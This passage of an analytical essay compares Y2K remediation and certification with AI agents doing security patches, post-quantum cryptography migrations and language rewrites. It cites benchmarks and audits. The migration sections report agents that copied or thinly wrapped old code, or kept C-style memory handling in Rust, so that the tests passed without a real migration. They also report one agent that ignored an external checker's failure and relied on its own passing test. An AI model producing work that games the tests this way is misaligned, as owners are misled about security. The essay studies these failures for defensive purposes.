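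Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing leaks of sensitive information, 62.1 per cent of failed repairs left some route for the leak open. One patch rejected certain symbolic links (files that point to other files) but left neighbouring upload routes unprotected. *ContraFix* (2026) describes a repair system that produced 77 incorrect patches that still passed its benchmark's checks. Of these, 44 were incomplete and 33 broke behaviour that should have stayed the same. In one case, several functions that updated the same table needed a safety check, but the patch added it to only one.

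People also miss places that need repair. *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?* (2026) notes that reports of a vulnerability often describe only one way to attack it, so the vendor fixes that one and finds the others later. *X.js* (2026), a study of JavaScript packages, lists 94 security advisories for which the published attack still worked on the version listed as repaired. Some of these advisories may have named the wrong version. But for two packages, the attack also worked on the latest release, which all the advisories listed as safe. Users were downloading those two releases more than 980,000 and 500,000 times a week.

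### Error rates in cryptographic code

Models have improved quickly at replacing cryptography. *Assessing and Enhancing Quantum Readiness in Mobile Apps* (Strauss, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2025) tested several models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini Flash 2.0. All could replace an old hash function with a newer one, usually by changing an argument or two, but none completed a post-quantum migration, which involved adding functions, changing several files and bringing in new libraries.

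Pallarés de Bonrostro, González-Tablas and González Vasco (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Migration of Code Fragments*, created 800 pairs of short Python fragments, each pairing old cryptography with a post-quantum version. They tested GPT-4.1 without extra training and trained three smaller or older models further on such pairs. The best of these three, GPT-4.1-mini, produced working code 92.5 per cent of the time, far more often than GPT-4.1. At that rate, the chance that ten independent fragments would all work is only 46 per cent. The method produced useful changes in real projects when the cryptography was in one module, but did worse in larger projects whose modules depended on one another.

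*Automated Phased Hybrid PQC-TLS Migration via DevSecOps Pipeline* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports 80 trials of using AI to migrate the encryption that protects web traffic. The trials produced 55 responses, of which 24 (43.6 per cent) failed because the model had invented a function's signature (its declared inputs and outputs) or given the function the wrong arguments. An automatic check of the code's structure missed these errors, which appeared only when the code ran. The abstract gives a single rate for all the responses and doesn't name the models, so readers can't use it to compare weaker models with stronger ones.

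The failures behind the 44 per cent rate are among the least dangerous bad fixes, because code that calls a function wrongly usually stops with an error the first time that part of it runs. The danger is in rarely used parts, such as the routine that replaces an expired key, which might not run until months later.

The newest models do far better on at least one small job. In *Can Coding Agents Migrate to Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, Alquwayfili tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on a file-signing program, and they passed every check in the four trials.

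### Error rates in AI-written patches

Researchers often judge a security patch by rerunning the attack that revealed the flaw. Shen and colleagues built PatchBench to find out how much this test misses. It contains 213 flaws from 32 C and C++ projects, all chosen because the faulty code was some distance from where the program crashed. The team moved old flaws into newer versions of the code and altered the code around them, so that a model could not simply reproduce a published patch from its training data.

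They then tested each patch with many variations of the attack and with harmless inputs. To count as correct, a patch had to stop every variation, pass the project's own tests and match the output of a carefully checked reference repair on the harmless inputs. Across 11 agents, an average of 83.1 per cent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45.3 per cent of tasks ended with a patch that met all the requirements.

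Stronger models did better. The table compares models from the same company, all running in an open-source agent program called OpenHands:

| Model | Stopped the reported crash | Met all the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.2% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1% | 58.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9% | 38.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 44.1% |

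GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol stopped almost the same number of crashes, but the newer model produced many more correct patches. The best result was 59.2 per cent, from GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program. Raising the budget from $5 to as much as $25 per task added only about two percentage points.

Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the crash but failed the other tests, 41 added a narrow check near the crash, as in mruby. Other agents removed too much code. One stopped an overflow in a network tool by deleting the whole block that extracted information about encrypted connections.

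PatchBench overstates how often agents get ordinary patches wrong, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose flaws that are hard to trace. But when they read the Codex patches that had passed every test, they found that 7.1 per cent still left part of the underlying fault unfixed.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, set a wider range of tasks. *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed patches that had passed all the automatic checks. Two general patching agents got 38 and 46 per cent of these patches wrong. Two of the more accurate competition systems got 16 and 21 per cent wrong, while another had no wrong patches, probably because it filtered them strictly. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several attacks, run it on random inputs or have a model review it. The errors included putting an arbitrary limit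 on a loop that should have ended by itself, and causing a memory leak by deleting a line that released memory.

The error rate also depends on the kind of flaw. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that one of the competition's patching systems got 1 of 33 patches wrong for flaws the organisers had planted, but 10 of 14 for flaws they had not intended. One of the wrong patches caught the error message and left the flaw in place.

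Rates are much lower for systems that companies use on their own software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in vulnerability research, cites OpenAI's Defense Factory, a patching pipeline for selected partners. Engineers rolled back 0.53 per cent of its fixes. For comparison, the review cites an older study in which about 7 per cent of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability.

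The two figures measure different things. Engineers usually roll back a fix because it has visibly broken something, but an incomplete fix may cause no visible trouble. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* says that the pipeline independently retests deployed fixes, which should reveal some incomplete ones. However, the mruby patch would have passed a retest that only repeated the original attack. The low rate is therefore good evidence that AI-written patches rarely disrupt the software in this pipeline, but weaker evidence that they remove the flaws.

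An organisation could measure the error rate on its own code, but a sample can't easily establish the very low rate that some upgrades need. If reviewers inspect 300 random edits and find no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, because a sample that size would contain no errors about 5 per cent of the time at that rate (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An upgrade with 100 independent edits would then be entirely correct only 37 per cent of the time. To support a rate of one in 2,000 with the same confidence, reviewers would need to find no errors in almost 6,000 edits. For an upgrade of a few hundred edits, checking every edit is easier.

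## Testing: making the property visible

A reviewer can judge whether an edit looks right by reading it, but someone has to run the software to find out whether it works. Y2K teams could test this unusually well by setting the computer's clock forward.

GAO circulated a draft guide to Y2K testing in June 1998 and published the final version in November. Nextgov's *GAO circulates draft Y2K testing guide* (1998) lists its five steps. Agencies were to arrange the staff, schedules and plans for testing, then test each unit of a program, the units together, the whole system, and finally the chain of systems behind a service. Rona Stillman, GAO's chief scientist for computers, compared the work to "sweeping the freeway with a toothbrush". An executive at CACI, which sold Y2K services, admired the guide but doubted that agencies still had time to follow it.

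### Setting the clock forward

For a single program, engineers ran much the same tests three times. BCS's *Year 2000 testing approach*, guidance from Britain's professional society for computing, describes the sequence:

1. In the baseline test, they run the old program and save its results.
2. In the present-day test, they run the repaired program at the current date and compare. A difference means that the repair has changed something it should have left alone.
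3. In the future-date test, they set the clock forward to dates that might cause trouble and run the program again.

The comparison in the second test works only if programmers change nothing else at the same time. ADTmag's *The next step Validating year 2000 compliance* (2001) reports that experts advise against making other functional changes during a Y2K repair, with few exceptions.

The overdue-loan program shows why engineers needed the third test. Suppose that it is 31 December and a loan is due on 15 January, so the program should not send a reminder:

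| Date on the clock | Stored due date | Unrepaired program | Repaired program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 1998 | 990115 | No reminder | No reminder |
| 31 December 1999 | 000115 | Wrong reminder | No reminder |

With the clock set to 1998, the original and repaired programs behave identically, so the test can show that the repair did no damage but not that it fixed anything. When the clock is moved forward a year, the two programs behave differently.

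The 1998 run also shows what result to expect from the 1999 run. A loan due in 15 days is not overdue, whatever the year, so testers could move the clock and the loan dates forward together and expect the same result. BCS advised testers to match the baseline to comparable dates, such as the end of the same accounting period. A test oracle is the means of deciding whether a result is correct. In Y2K work, the old program could serve as the oracle for much of what the new one did, as long as testers ran the old program at a date it could handle.

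Testers needed to try several dates besides New Year's Day. Route Fifty's *Do not pass Go, do not collect 2000 without the dating game* (1999) lists 29 February 2000, because some programmers had thought that 2000 was not a leap year; 10 October 2000, the first date to need all eight digits when written as 10/10/2000; and 31 December 2000, the 366th day of the year. The dates that mattered depended on the program, because programs that worked with future dates were most likely to fail before the new year, while those that worked with past dates were most likely to fail after it. Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* (1999) reports that GAO wanted agencies to test both forward and backward in time.

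Changing the clock on a shared machine caused trouble with software licences and passwords, so ESJ's *The Need for Year 2000 Testing* (1999) recommended tools that only simulated the date. According to CFO, a subsidiary of the Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi used one called TicToc, which made old software accept any chosen date as today's and cost between $10,000 and $30,000.

End-to-end tests were harder to arrange because they involved many systems, some of them belonging to other organisations. The Defense Department planned them around "threads", one of which followed a soldier's request for ammunition through the systems for supply, transport and reordering. The command that watches North American airspace identified 65 systems that it needed to warn of an attack. GAO claimed only that thorough testing gave "reasonable, but not absolute, assurance".

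Setting the clock forward also can't reveal a fault in code that no test runs. ADTmag therefore makes it a condition of compliance to have enough test data to exercise all the changed code. In another column from Route Fifty's *Beat the Clock* series, Phil Carrai says that regression suites, the tests companies already used to check that software still behaved as before, typically covered less than 20 per cent of a program's date logic. Carrai was president of McCabe & Associates, which charged $50,000 to analyse the testing of 250,000 lines of code. He admitted his bias and gave no data. His claim is plausible, because companies had written those tests to check payrolls and invoices rather than how programs handled the change of century. If he was right, a company that relied on its old tests could pass every one with more than four-fifths of its date logic unchecked.

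### What could take the clock's place

A tester could make unrepaired software fail by setting the clock forward, without knowing where the fault was. In an equivalent test for a security upgrade, the old version would have to fail and the new version would have to pass.

An engineer can test a patch for a known vulnerability by running the attack that revealed it, which should succeed before the patch and fail afterwards. But this checks only one case, like testing a Y2K repair with a single date. Many of the AI-written patches in PatchBench passed this test but failed others.

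Engineers replacing cryptography can switch off the old method in a test environment, for example by deleting an old hash function from a shared library or setting a server to refuse old encryption. Any program that still depends on the old method then stops working, even if the inventory missed it. This is the closest equivalent to setting the clock forward in Y2K testing, because one action exposes many faults in unknown places. Google did something similar when it put IDs above ten billion in its tests. However, switching off the old method will not find code that no test runs, or a program that carries its own copy of the old function.

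To test a rewrite in Rust, engineers can remove the old C files and the C compiler, then rebuild the software. If part of the program still needs C, the build should fail. A successful build shows that the C is gone, but not that the new code does the same job or uses Rust safely.

Y2K testers knew what would trigger the fault, but a security tester looking for flaws that nobody has found has to guess what an attacker will try.

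### Tests that pass on untouched code

At least one test should fail before an agent fixes a bug and pass afterwards, but when an agent moves a working program to a new language, all the tests pass before it starts. Suppose engineers record the old program's responses to a thousand inputs and require the new version to match them. The old program matches by definition, however many inputs they record, so an agent that changes nothing would pass.

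Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Refactor Bench*, call this problem "blindness". To measure it, they chose 20 migrations of real open-source projects, including the database SQLite and the compression library zlib. Seven replace the programming language and seven replace the framework around which the program is organised. Three move the program to a different kind of host system, and three replace the tools that build it. An agent receives the original program, instructions and between 6 and 30 hours, but never sees the tests. Its work then goes through three stages:

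1. **Migration audit.** A language model reads the old and new code and answers specific questions about whether the new technology has really replaced the old. It has to cite evidence for any failure, and it judges each question three times, with the majority deciding.
2. **Fixed tests.** The new version has to match the recorded behaviour of the original. There are 130,118 checks across the 20 projects, and one mismatch is enough to fail.
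3. **Agent-written tests.** Six other coding agents get both versions and an hour each to find a difference. An agent's opinion counts for nothing. It has to produce a test that passes on the original and repeatedly fails on the new version.

Hong and colleagues ran eight models in 26 configurations, for a total of 520 runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| Failed the audit and at least one fixed test | 150 |
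| Failed the audit but passed every fixed test | 30 |
| Completed the migration but failed at least one fixed test | 252 |
| Passed both stages, but another agent found a difference | 60 |
| Passed all three stages | 28 |

A company with only the fixed tests would have accepted 118 of these runs. Just 28 of them passed all three stages.

In the 30 runs in the second row, the agents did not really migrate the code. Some copied the old code or wrapped it in a thin layer of the new language. In five other runs, the agent rewrote cmark, a text-formatting program, from C to Rust statement by statement, but kept C's manual memory management. The result passed every test but lacked the memory safety that was the reason for moving to Rust. An owner who saw only the test results would think the memory errors were gone.

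Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 58 per cent passed at least 99 per cent of the fixed checks, but only 26 per cent passed them all. The other 252 runs broke something, though 18 of them failed only one check. In a web application with 21,769 checks, four models failed the same one, a check on the form of the site's addresses, and their mistake would have broken users' bookmarks.

The agents in the third stage found differences that nobody had thought to test. ChartMuseum, for example, accepts uploads in two forms and has a separate code path for each. After the migration, an extra space in a request could send an upload down the wrong code path. That might only be a nuisance, but it could open a security hole if only one of the two paths checked the upload properly. When an agent found a difference, it took a median of 17 minutes.

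Whether a submission passed depended heavily on which models tested it. Two of the six testers used Claude Opus 5 and found differences in more than half of the 88 submissions they examined. The other four found them in 22 to 26 per cent. Without the two strongest testers, 46 submissions would have passed instead of 28. The audit was more consistent. Two human researchers judged 156 of the runs and agreed with the model on 140. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the model was stricter.

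Language rewrites did worst, with only 4 of 182 runs passing all three stages. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at high reasoning effort, passed on 5 of the 20 projects, and on 13 projects no model passed. But the study dates from August 2026 and did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, so these rates may be out of date.

The rates are also lower than an owner could achieve. Each run was a single attempt, and the agent never learned which hidden tests it had failed. An owner could send the failures back for correction, and a run that missed one check in 21,769 might need only a small change. CodeMeepo, which ran its tests after each milestone, passed nearly all of them.

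Even a perfect agent would need some check other than the recorded tests to show that it had done the work. FreshBrew's coverage check would not be enough, because an unchanged program keeps all its coverage.

Hong and colleagues counted every change in behaviour as an error, but a security upgrade is supposed to change how the program responds to an attack. If the old C program reads outside its memory when it receives a malformed file, the Rust version should not do the same. Y2K teams handled this by expecting the same results as before at current dates and correct results at dates after 1999. The owner of a security upgrade similarly needs a list of the differences the upgrade is meant to cause, so that testers can treat any others as suspect.

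### A program that agrees with itself

A program can also pass tests of its new features and still be incompatible with other software. Alquwayfili studied this with a program that signs files so that the recipient can check whether anyone has altered them. Agents had to replace RSA, an old signature method, with ML-DSA, one of the new post-quantum standards. A written contract specified the key format, the error codes and a short label that both the signer and verifier had to use.

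The natural test, signing a file and verifying it with the same program, still passes if the signing and verifying code share a mistake. In two attempts, the agent put each key's raw bytes in a standard wrapper without the structure that belongs inside, and wrote a loader that expected the same format. The program could read its own keys, but OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library, rejected them. As with the two pivot years in Y2K windowing, the conflict appeared only when programs shared a file.

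Alquwayfili therefore tested each program against OpenSSL in both directions. If A is the new program and B is OpenSSL, the two main requirements are:

- B accepts A's signature on a file, using A's public key and the required label.
- A accepts B's signature on the same terms, using B's public key.

The new program also had to reject altered files, wrong keys and wrong labels. A program that accepted everything would meet the two main requirements, so these rejections mattered just as much. There were 40 checks in all.

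Alquwayfili ran 160 migration attempts with three fairly small models, one of them in two configurations. In 52 attempts, the finished program could verify its own signatures, but 12 of those 52 programs (23 per cent) failed an external requirement. The 12 included all 11 self-verifying programs produced by Qwen3-Coder and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The third model, Qwen3.8, completed 36 of 40 migrations when it could take in about 128,000 tokens (pieces of text) at a time, but only 4 of 40 when the limit was about 32,000.

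In half of the attempts, the agent could use the external checker, but this did not raise the number of successes in any configuration. One agent learned from the checker that OpenSSL could not load its keys. It then ran its own sign-and-verify test, which passed, and left the faulty code unchanged. Making the external check compulsory might have worked better, but the study did not test that.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 passed every check in four exploratory trials, each of which took under seven minutes. In two of the trials, the agent had no access to the checker. These results show that the best current agents can do the job, but four trials on one small program are too few to estimate how often they would fail. The checks also don't cover everything that matters in cryptography. For example, a program could pass all 40 and still reveal its private key through tiny differences in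 how long it takes to sign.

### When protection disappears without an error

If OpenSSL rejects a key, somebody sees an error message. *Nothing Breaks* (Han, 2026) describes changes that remove protection without any such sign. A non-failing security regression is a change that violates a security property in a way an existing tool could detect, while the service still starts, its settings are valid, its tests pass and its users can connect.

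Han's main example is SSH, a system for logging in to remote computers. An SSH server keeps a list of the methods it will use to agree on an encryption key. If an engineer deletes the post-quantum methods from the list, the server and the computers connecting to it settle on an older method, and everything still works. No attacker yet has a quantum computer that could break the older method and so reveal the loss, but any traffic recorded in the meantime would be exposed later.

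Han distinguishes declared protection, which a server's settings specify, from delivered protection, which a particular connection receives. The two can differ even when nobody attacks the server. In one test, two websites shared an address on nginx, a popular web server. One site's settings specified post-quantum encryption, but nginx used the default site's settings to select the encryption before it had identified which site the visitor wanted. Visitors got the older kind of encryption, even though the site's settings were valid.

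To compare ways of detecting such losses, Han built 16 configurations, each with one change from a sound original. Six of the changes removed post-quantum protection for at least one kind of client software. The other ten were legitimate.

| What the check examined | Losses found |
|---|---|
| The file that an engineer would normally review | 2 of 6 |
| The full settings in effect, as reported by the server software | 4 of 6 |
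| The encryption that a real connection received | 6 of 6 |

The second check found the nginx problem only if the check's author knew the rule about default sites. None of the checks flagged any of the ten legitimate changes, but ten constructed cases are too few to estimate how often the checks would raise false alarms in practice.

The perfect score depends on the client used in the test. In one of the six cases, a client that accepted only post-quantum encryption still got it, so the test missed the loss. The server still offered the new method but had moved it down its list of methods, and an ordinary client ended up with the old one.

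Han found that SSH testers can't solve this by choosing a better client. Current SSH software uses two families of post-quantum methods, ML-KEM and NTRU Prime, and some clients support only one. Han set up a server that offered both, then removed one family at a time:

| Methods the server offers | OpenSSH 9.6 | OpenSSH 10.5 | Client in the Go language's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both families | Post-quantum | Post-quantum | Post-quantum |
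| NTRU Prime only | Post-quantum | Post-quantum | Old method |
| ML-KEM only | Old method | Post-quantum | Post-quantum |

OpenSSH 9.6 detects the loss of NTRU Prime, and the Go client detects the loss of ML-KEM. The newest client detects neither, because it can switch to whichever family remains. An owner therefore needs at least two clients to catch both losses, and should choose them from the software that connects to the server. End-to-end Y2K testing required partners for a similar reason, although those partners all used the same date.

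Automatic scanners already collect some of this evidence, but companies often set their release systems to check only the overall grade. Han removed post-quantum encryption from a web server and scanned it with testssl.sh, a common auditing tool. The detailed report recorded the loss, but the grade stayed at A+, whereas a weak RSA key lowered it to B. An organisation that wants to protect its post-quantum upgrade therefore has to make its release system check which encryption method the server actually uses.

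Coding agents can cause such losses during routine maintenance: with no adversary present, GPT-5.1 removed the post-quantum protection in 5 of 180 trials.

### Which properties a test can reveal

Security properties differ greatly in how much a passing test proves. The table ranks seven of them, starting with the easiest to test:

| Property | Useful test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
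| Keys and signatures work with other software | Exchange them with an independent program | Programs and formats outside the test |
| A known attack no longer works | Run the attack before and after the change | Variations on the attack |
| Connections use the new encryption | Connect with every important kind of client | Clients outside the sample |
| Nothing depends on the old method | Switch it off | Code that no test runs, and private copies |
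| Users can open only their own records | Try every type of user on every type of record | Rules that nobody wrote down |
| No input causes a memory error | Feed the program many hostile inputs | Every input not tried |
| The program contains no hidden malicious function | Search the code and watch it run | A trigger that nobody guesses |

The properties near the top concern a specific event that a tester can trigger, while those near the bottom require that something never happens, whatever the input. A century contains only 36,525 days, so a Y2K team could in principle have run a simple program on every one, but the number of possible inputs soon becomes unmanageable. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Random tests cover a negligible fraction of them.

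A proof can cover every input at once. The Rust compiler's memory checks amount to a limited proof, so testers only have to check the "unsafe" blocks and any remaining C libraries for memory errors. This is the best reason to rewrite a program in Rust instead of making a long series of patches. The cmark runs show that the owner still has to confirm that the agent used Rust's protections and didn't just reproduce the C program in Rust syntax.

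Engineers can get some of the same benefit without switching programming languages. They can have a single function send all commands to the database, and make it accept only fixed text as the command and take the visitor's text separately. Code that pastes the two together will then fail to compile, so the compiler finds every place the agent missed, including places that no test runs.

Proving that a whole rewritten program behaves like the original is much harder. Hong and colleagues consider formal verification the stronger approach, but they argue that existing methods need a way to relate the meanings of the two programs. Rewriting a whole repository in another language doesn't provide one, they argue, so they used agents to look for differences instead. Proof is easier for small, critical parts, such as the routine that decides whether a user may open a record.

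A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down. An engineer could prove that the file-signing program always accepts its own signatures, and OpenSSL would still reject its keys. Engineers therefore still need to test proven programs with independent software.

Attack-based testing is most useful where nobody can write down the full property. Agents could search for security flaws the way Hong and colleagues had them search for changes in behaviour. The owner would give an agent both versions of the program, ask for an attack that works on the new one, and accept only attacks that run. Some attacks would also work on the old version, showing that the upgrade had left a flaw in place.

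Testers don't always need to know the right answer in advance. Alquwayfili cites Frankencerts, a 2014 method that creates strange certificates (the digital documents websites use to prove their identity) and tests several security libraries with them. If one library accepts a certificate that another rejects, at least one of them may be wrong. The method can't find a mistake that all the libraries share. Alquwayfili also cites BaxBench, a benchmark that attacks AI-written web services and shows that some can pass their functional tests and still be vulnerable.

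Attacking software can prove that it has a flaw but not that it has none, because a better tester or more time might find one. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and the weaker testers suggests that owners should use the strongest model they can get, since attackers may do the same. They should also repeat the search when a better model appears, even if the software has not changed. Y2K testers did not have this problem, because a program that handled 29 February 2000 correctly in a 1999 test would do so again on the day unless someone altered it or the systems around it.

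## Certification and independent verification

After testing, somebody has to decide whether the system is ready and tell the people who depend on it. During the Y2K work, an agency could report that a system was compliant, meaning that it would handle dates after 1999 correctly. It could certify the system, which required a manager to sign a statement that it met a written standard. It could also seek independent verification, in which people outside the repair team checked the work. The official totals rarely showed which systems outsiders had tested and which the programmers had simply declared finished.

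### How the percentages rose

In May 1997 the major federal agencies counted 21 per cent of their mission-critical systems as compliant. The figure was about 40 per cent a year later, according to GAO, and 99.9 per cent by December 1999. The rollover caused little disruption, which suggests that the final figure was roughly right. The earlier figures, which managers needed to decide where to send people and money, were much less trustworthy.

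The percentage of systems counted as ready for Y2K can rise without any repairs if unready systems are dropped from the list. Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* puts the Defense Department's figure for August 1998 at 42 per cent of 2,965 mission-critical systems. The Defense Department Inspector General's *Summary of DoD Year 2000 Audit and Inspection Reports II* (1999) puts it at 1,670 out of 2,306, or 72 per cent, by February 1999. The list had shrunk by 659 systems in six months. If those systems had all stayed on it and none had been ready, the February figure would have been 56 per cent (1,670 ÷ 2,965). A department could properly drop a system that it had retired or wrongly called critical, but the percentage didn't show how much of the rise came from repairs.

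A progress figure could also measure the wrong thing. Lieberman, the department's assistant inspector general for auditing, described status reports from its large computer centres that showed 60 per cent of the operating software as compliant. The reports omitted that there were no compliant domains, the complete environments in which customers' programs ran. A coding agent's report that it has converted 97 of 100 files can mislead in the same way if the security property requires all 100 to be converted.

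### Fourteen systems at the Commerce Department

In November 1998 the Commerce Department reported that 367 of its 458 critical systems, or 80 per cent, were compliant. The Inspector General's *Department Is Working to Improve Accuracy of Reporting Y2K Compliance Status* (1999) examined 14 systems at seven bureaus to check what such figures meant. The inspectors chose systems that were reported as compliant and looked most important to each bureau, then asked for the test plans, test cases and results.

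| What the inspectors found | Systems out of 14 |
|---|---|
| They could not confirm that the system was compliant | 3 |
| The bureau had very little evidence of adequate testing | 8 |
| The system was not critical after all | 5 |
| The system was compliant and had needed little or no repair | 10 |
| The system was critical and relied heavily on dates | 3 |

A system can appear in more than one row. The three systems in the last row were the most likely to cause serious trouble. One handled export licences, and its bureau had repaired 75 per cent of the program's modules but had not tested it thoroughly with dates after 1999. Another, at the Patent and Trademark Office, had been able to handle the new century from the start, but nobody could produce test documents for it. Only the third, an accounts system at the standards institute NIST, had documents that supported the claim that it could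 handle the new century.

The inspectors looked for important systems, but most of the fourteen they picked had needed almost no work. One repair only widened the year on a printed report, and another system on the critical list had not run since 1995. A hand-picked sample this small can't establish an error rate for the whole department.

At most bureaus, the technical staff who had made a system compliant also declared it compliant. The department's new chief information officer had warned in October 1998 that the reported number might be "too optimistic". After the inspection, he arranged for a contractor to check 40 of the most important systems and told bureau heads to sign their monthly status reports.

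### The 430 Defense systems

The best-known audit of this kind was the Defense Department inspector general's Report 98-147, from June 1998. In November 1997, the department had reported 430 mission-critical systems as compliant. The auditors checked whether managers had followed the department's certification rules for a sample of these systems, and estimated from it that managers had properly certified only 109 of the 430, or about 25 per cent.

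Two press reports did not describe this finding quite accurately. Route Fifty's *IG* reported that managers had tested only 25 per cent of the systems before certifying them, and Nextgov reported that only 25 per cent were compliant. The auditors had found that, for 75 per cent of the systems, the department made a claim without following its own rules for supporting it. A system without a proper certificate might still have worked perfectly, so the figure did not measure how many systems would fail.

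Even the auditors used "certified" and "compliant" loosely. In March 1999 Lieberman told Congress that the department had "certified" 24 per cent of its mission-critical systems by February 1998 and 72 per cent a year later. His office's summary report that month gives the same percentages for the systems the department had reported as compliant.

According to Lieberman, the department's first Y2K plan was unclear about what certification required, and its branches didn't enforce the rules that did exist. Some managers had certified systems without testing or inspecting them, and others had relied on statements from other organisations. Lieberman told Nextgov that many managers had not known that "compliant" meant tested. The Pentagon's special assistant for Y2K, Bill Curtis, blamed fear of delivering bad news.

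The Defense Special Weapons Agency, which managed the nuclear stockpile, had tested three systems but classified 13 as ready. Its acting director, George Ullrich, wrote that the agency had followed the first version of the plan, which did not require tests. "Systems could be self-certified with the aid of a checklist," he explained. He agreed to review all the systems.

By September 1998, 74 audits and inspections had found inaccurate reports, and nearly all the errors made the reporter's progress look better than it was, according to the Defense Department Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (1998). Honest mistakes in compiling figures would have gone in both directions, so asking people to add up more carefully would not have fixed the problem.

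Curtis said the June audit "caused such a stink" that the department began to require dual certifications. It also required independent tests for every mission-critical system. Later audits found reporting problems less often. Of 142 audits and inspections up to early December 1998, 79 found them, compared with 10 of the 43 in the next summary. The inspector general cautioned that the audits might have differed in what they examined.

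The Defense Department Inspector General's *Guidance for the DoD Year 2000 Quarterly Report* (1999) found 40 discrepancies in the February 1999 figures. Staff had introduced 36 of them while combining the reports by hand, and the auditors judged that the errors were too few to distort the overall picture. They reached this view by comparing the department's totals with the figures its branches had sent in, so the audit showed that headquarters had copied the numbers fairly well but did not show whether the systems worked.

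### A submarine system certified too early

The Navy's Mark 2 combat control system directs torpedoes and missiles on attack submarines. The Defense Department Inspector General's *Year 2000 Status of the Combat Control System Mark 2* (1999) makes it possible to compare the date of its certificate with the dates of the evidence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 October 1997 | The Naval Sea Systems Command certifies the system with a one-page checklist |
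| May 1998 | Test results for the main processor |
| July 1998 | Documents record a Y2K repair to the communications processor |
| 6 November 1998 | A test plan lists three connected systems with Y2K problems |
| 29 January 1999 | A test report finds that the system and its connections work |
| March 1999 | The programme manager obtains the main processor's test results, because auditors have asked for them |

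The checklist stated that the Navy had reviewed each connection to another system, corrected it if necessary and verified that it worked. A year later, engineers were still repairing the systems at the other end of three of those connections. The command had also skipped the required review of the program's code and looked at design documents instead.

The eventual tests were good. The testers worked for the same naval laboratory as the system's engineers but did not work on the system. They tested it twice in the laboratory and once on a ship, setting the clocks forward to several critical dates. The inspector general's own computer engineer reviewed the work and thought it adequate. The Navy therefore ended up with a working system, but for more than a year its certificate had not been evidence that the system worked.

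The auditors wanted the Navy to check whether 127 other systems that the same command had certified by September 1998 had been tested enough. The Navy's chief information officer refused, citing the command's extensive tests. Some of these were exercises that involved many systems at once, and the auditors replied that such exercises were no substitute for rigorous tests of each system. A joint exercise uses only a few of a system's functions, so a system can complete it successfully and still have a fault in the others.

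### How independent verification worked

Independent verification and validation, or IV&V, separated the people who changed a system from those who judged it. The Commerce Department Inspector General describes the usual arrangement:

1. The repair team finishes its work and hands over its test documents.
2. An internal quality group or an outside contractor inspects the code, reviews the documents and runs tests.
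3. The checkers report to the manager whose work depends on the system.
4. If the report is satisfactory, that manager attests that the system is compliant.

The third step is easy to overlook. A programme office that receives the checkers' report has a schedule to meet, but the manager who pays benefits or issues licences will have to deal with any failure.

The Defense Department Inspector General's *Year 2000 Status of the Compliance Monitoring and Tracking System* (1999) describes how one system went through this process. The system helps the United States comply with its arms control treaties by tracking weapons and preparing notices for other countries. Its contractor, TRW, tested the software while developing it. Argonne National Laboratory then wrote its own test plans and ran the tests itself, with TRW staff present only to answer questions.

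Argonne's tests were sound, but the agency had reported that the system exchanged data with only one other system. The auditors read the system's documents, talked to the contractor and found more connections. The agency then signed agreements with the Army, Navy and Air Force in September 1999. It maintained that the March tests had covered these connections, though they weren't named, and repeated some of the tests to produce better records.

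Nobody could prove that the list of connections was now complete. The programme manager signed a statement that there were no others, and the auditors accepted it. An independent check can therefore still depend on the owner's word about what the system connects to.

Manufacturers advised hospitals not to test medical devices with built-in chips, so the Defense Department's health staff could not check them directly. Teams that included staff from the inspector general's office visited the manufacturers to review their testing. The department put 13 important health information systems through full IV&V and certified all of them. Today's owners of purchased software have a similar problem when they can't see its source code. They may not be able to repeat the vendor's tests, but they can ask how the vendor did them.

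IV&V was also slow, which limited how much anyone could do. The Commerce inspectors had planned to visit all 12 bureaus but stopped at seven so they could report sooner. In about 18 months, Lieberman's office issued 50 Y2K audit reports for a department with about 28,000 systems.

### Errors in systems already certified

The Social Security Administration had recognised the Y2K problem in 1989, and other agencies regarded it as a leader in addressing it. After certifying its programs, it checked them with a tool that searched for errors in how the code handled dates. By July 1999 the tool had covered about 92 per cent of the 284 mission-critical applications it could read and had found more than 1,500 errors in this certified software, an average of nearly six per application.

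GAO says the tool was meant to find defects introduced after certification. The total probably includes older errors too, since a scan shows where an error is but not when it was made. Many of the errors may have been harmless, but the agency had a ten-year start and its certified programs still contained over 1,500 date errors. An agency that never ran such a scan could not know how many it had.

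By July 1999 the agency had corrected, recertified and returned to service only about 44 of its 284 applications. By December it had recertified them all. It also stopped making optional changes to its software from September 1999 until the end of March 2000, so that they could not introduce new errors after recertification. Over the rollover weekend it found three small problems, such as emails dated 1900.

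Another 24 applications were not scanned. Thirteen were no longer in use, and one was no longer part of the agency's inventory. The other ten were incompatible with the tool and had only their original certificates.

The tool succeeded where certification had failed mainly because it worked from the code itself, rather than from the programmers' account of what they had changed or their opinion of which parts needed another look. It also searched every line of a program and cost little enough to run again after each correction.

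### Parnas on inspections

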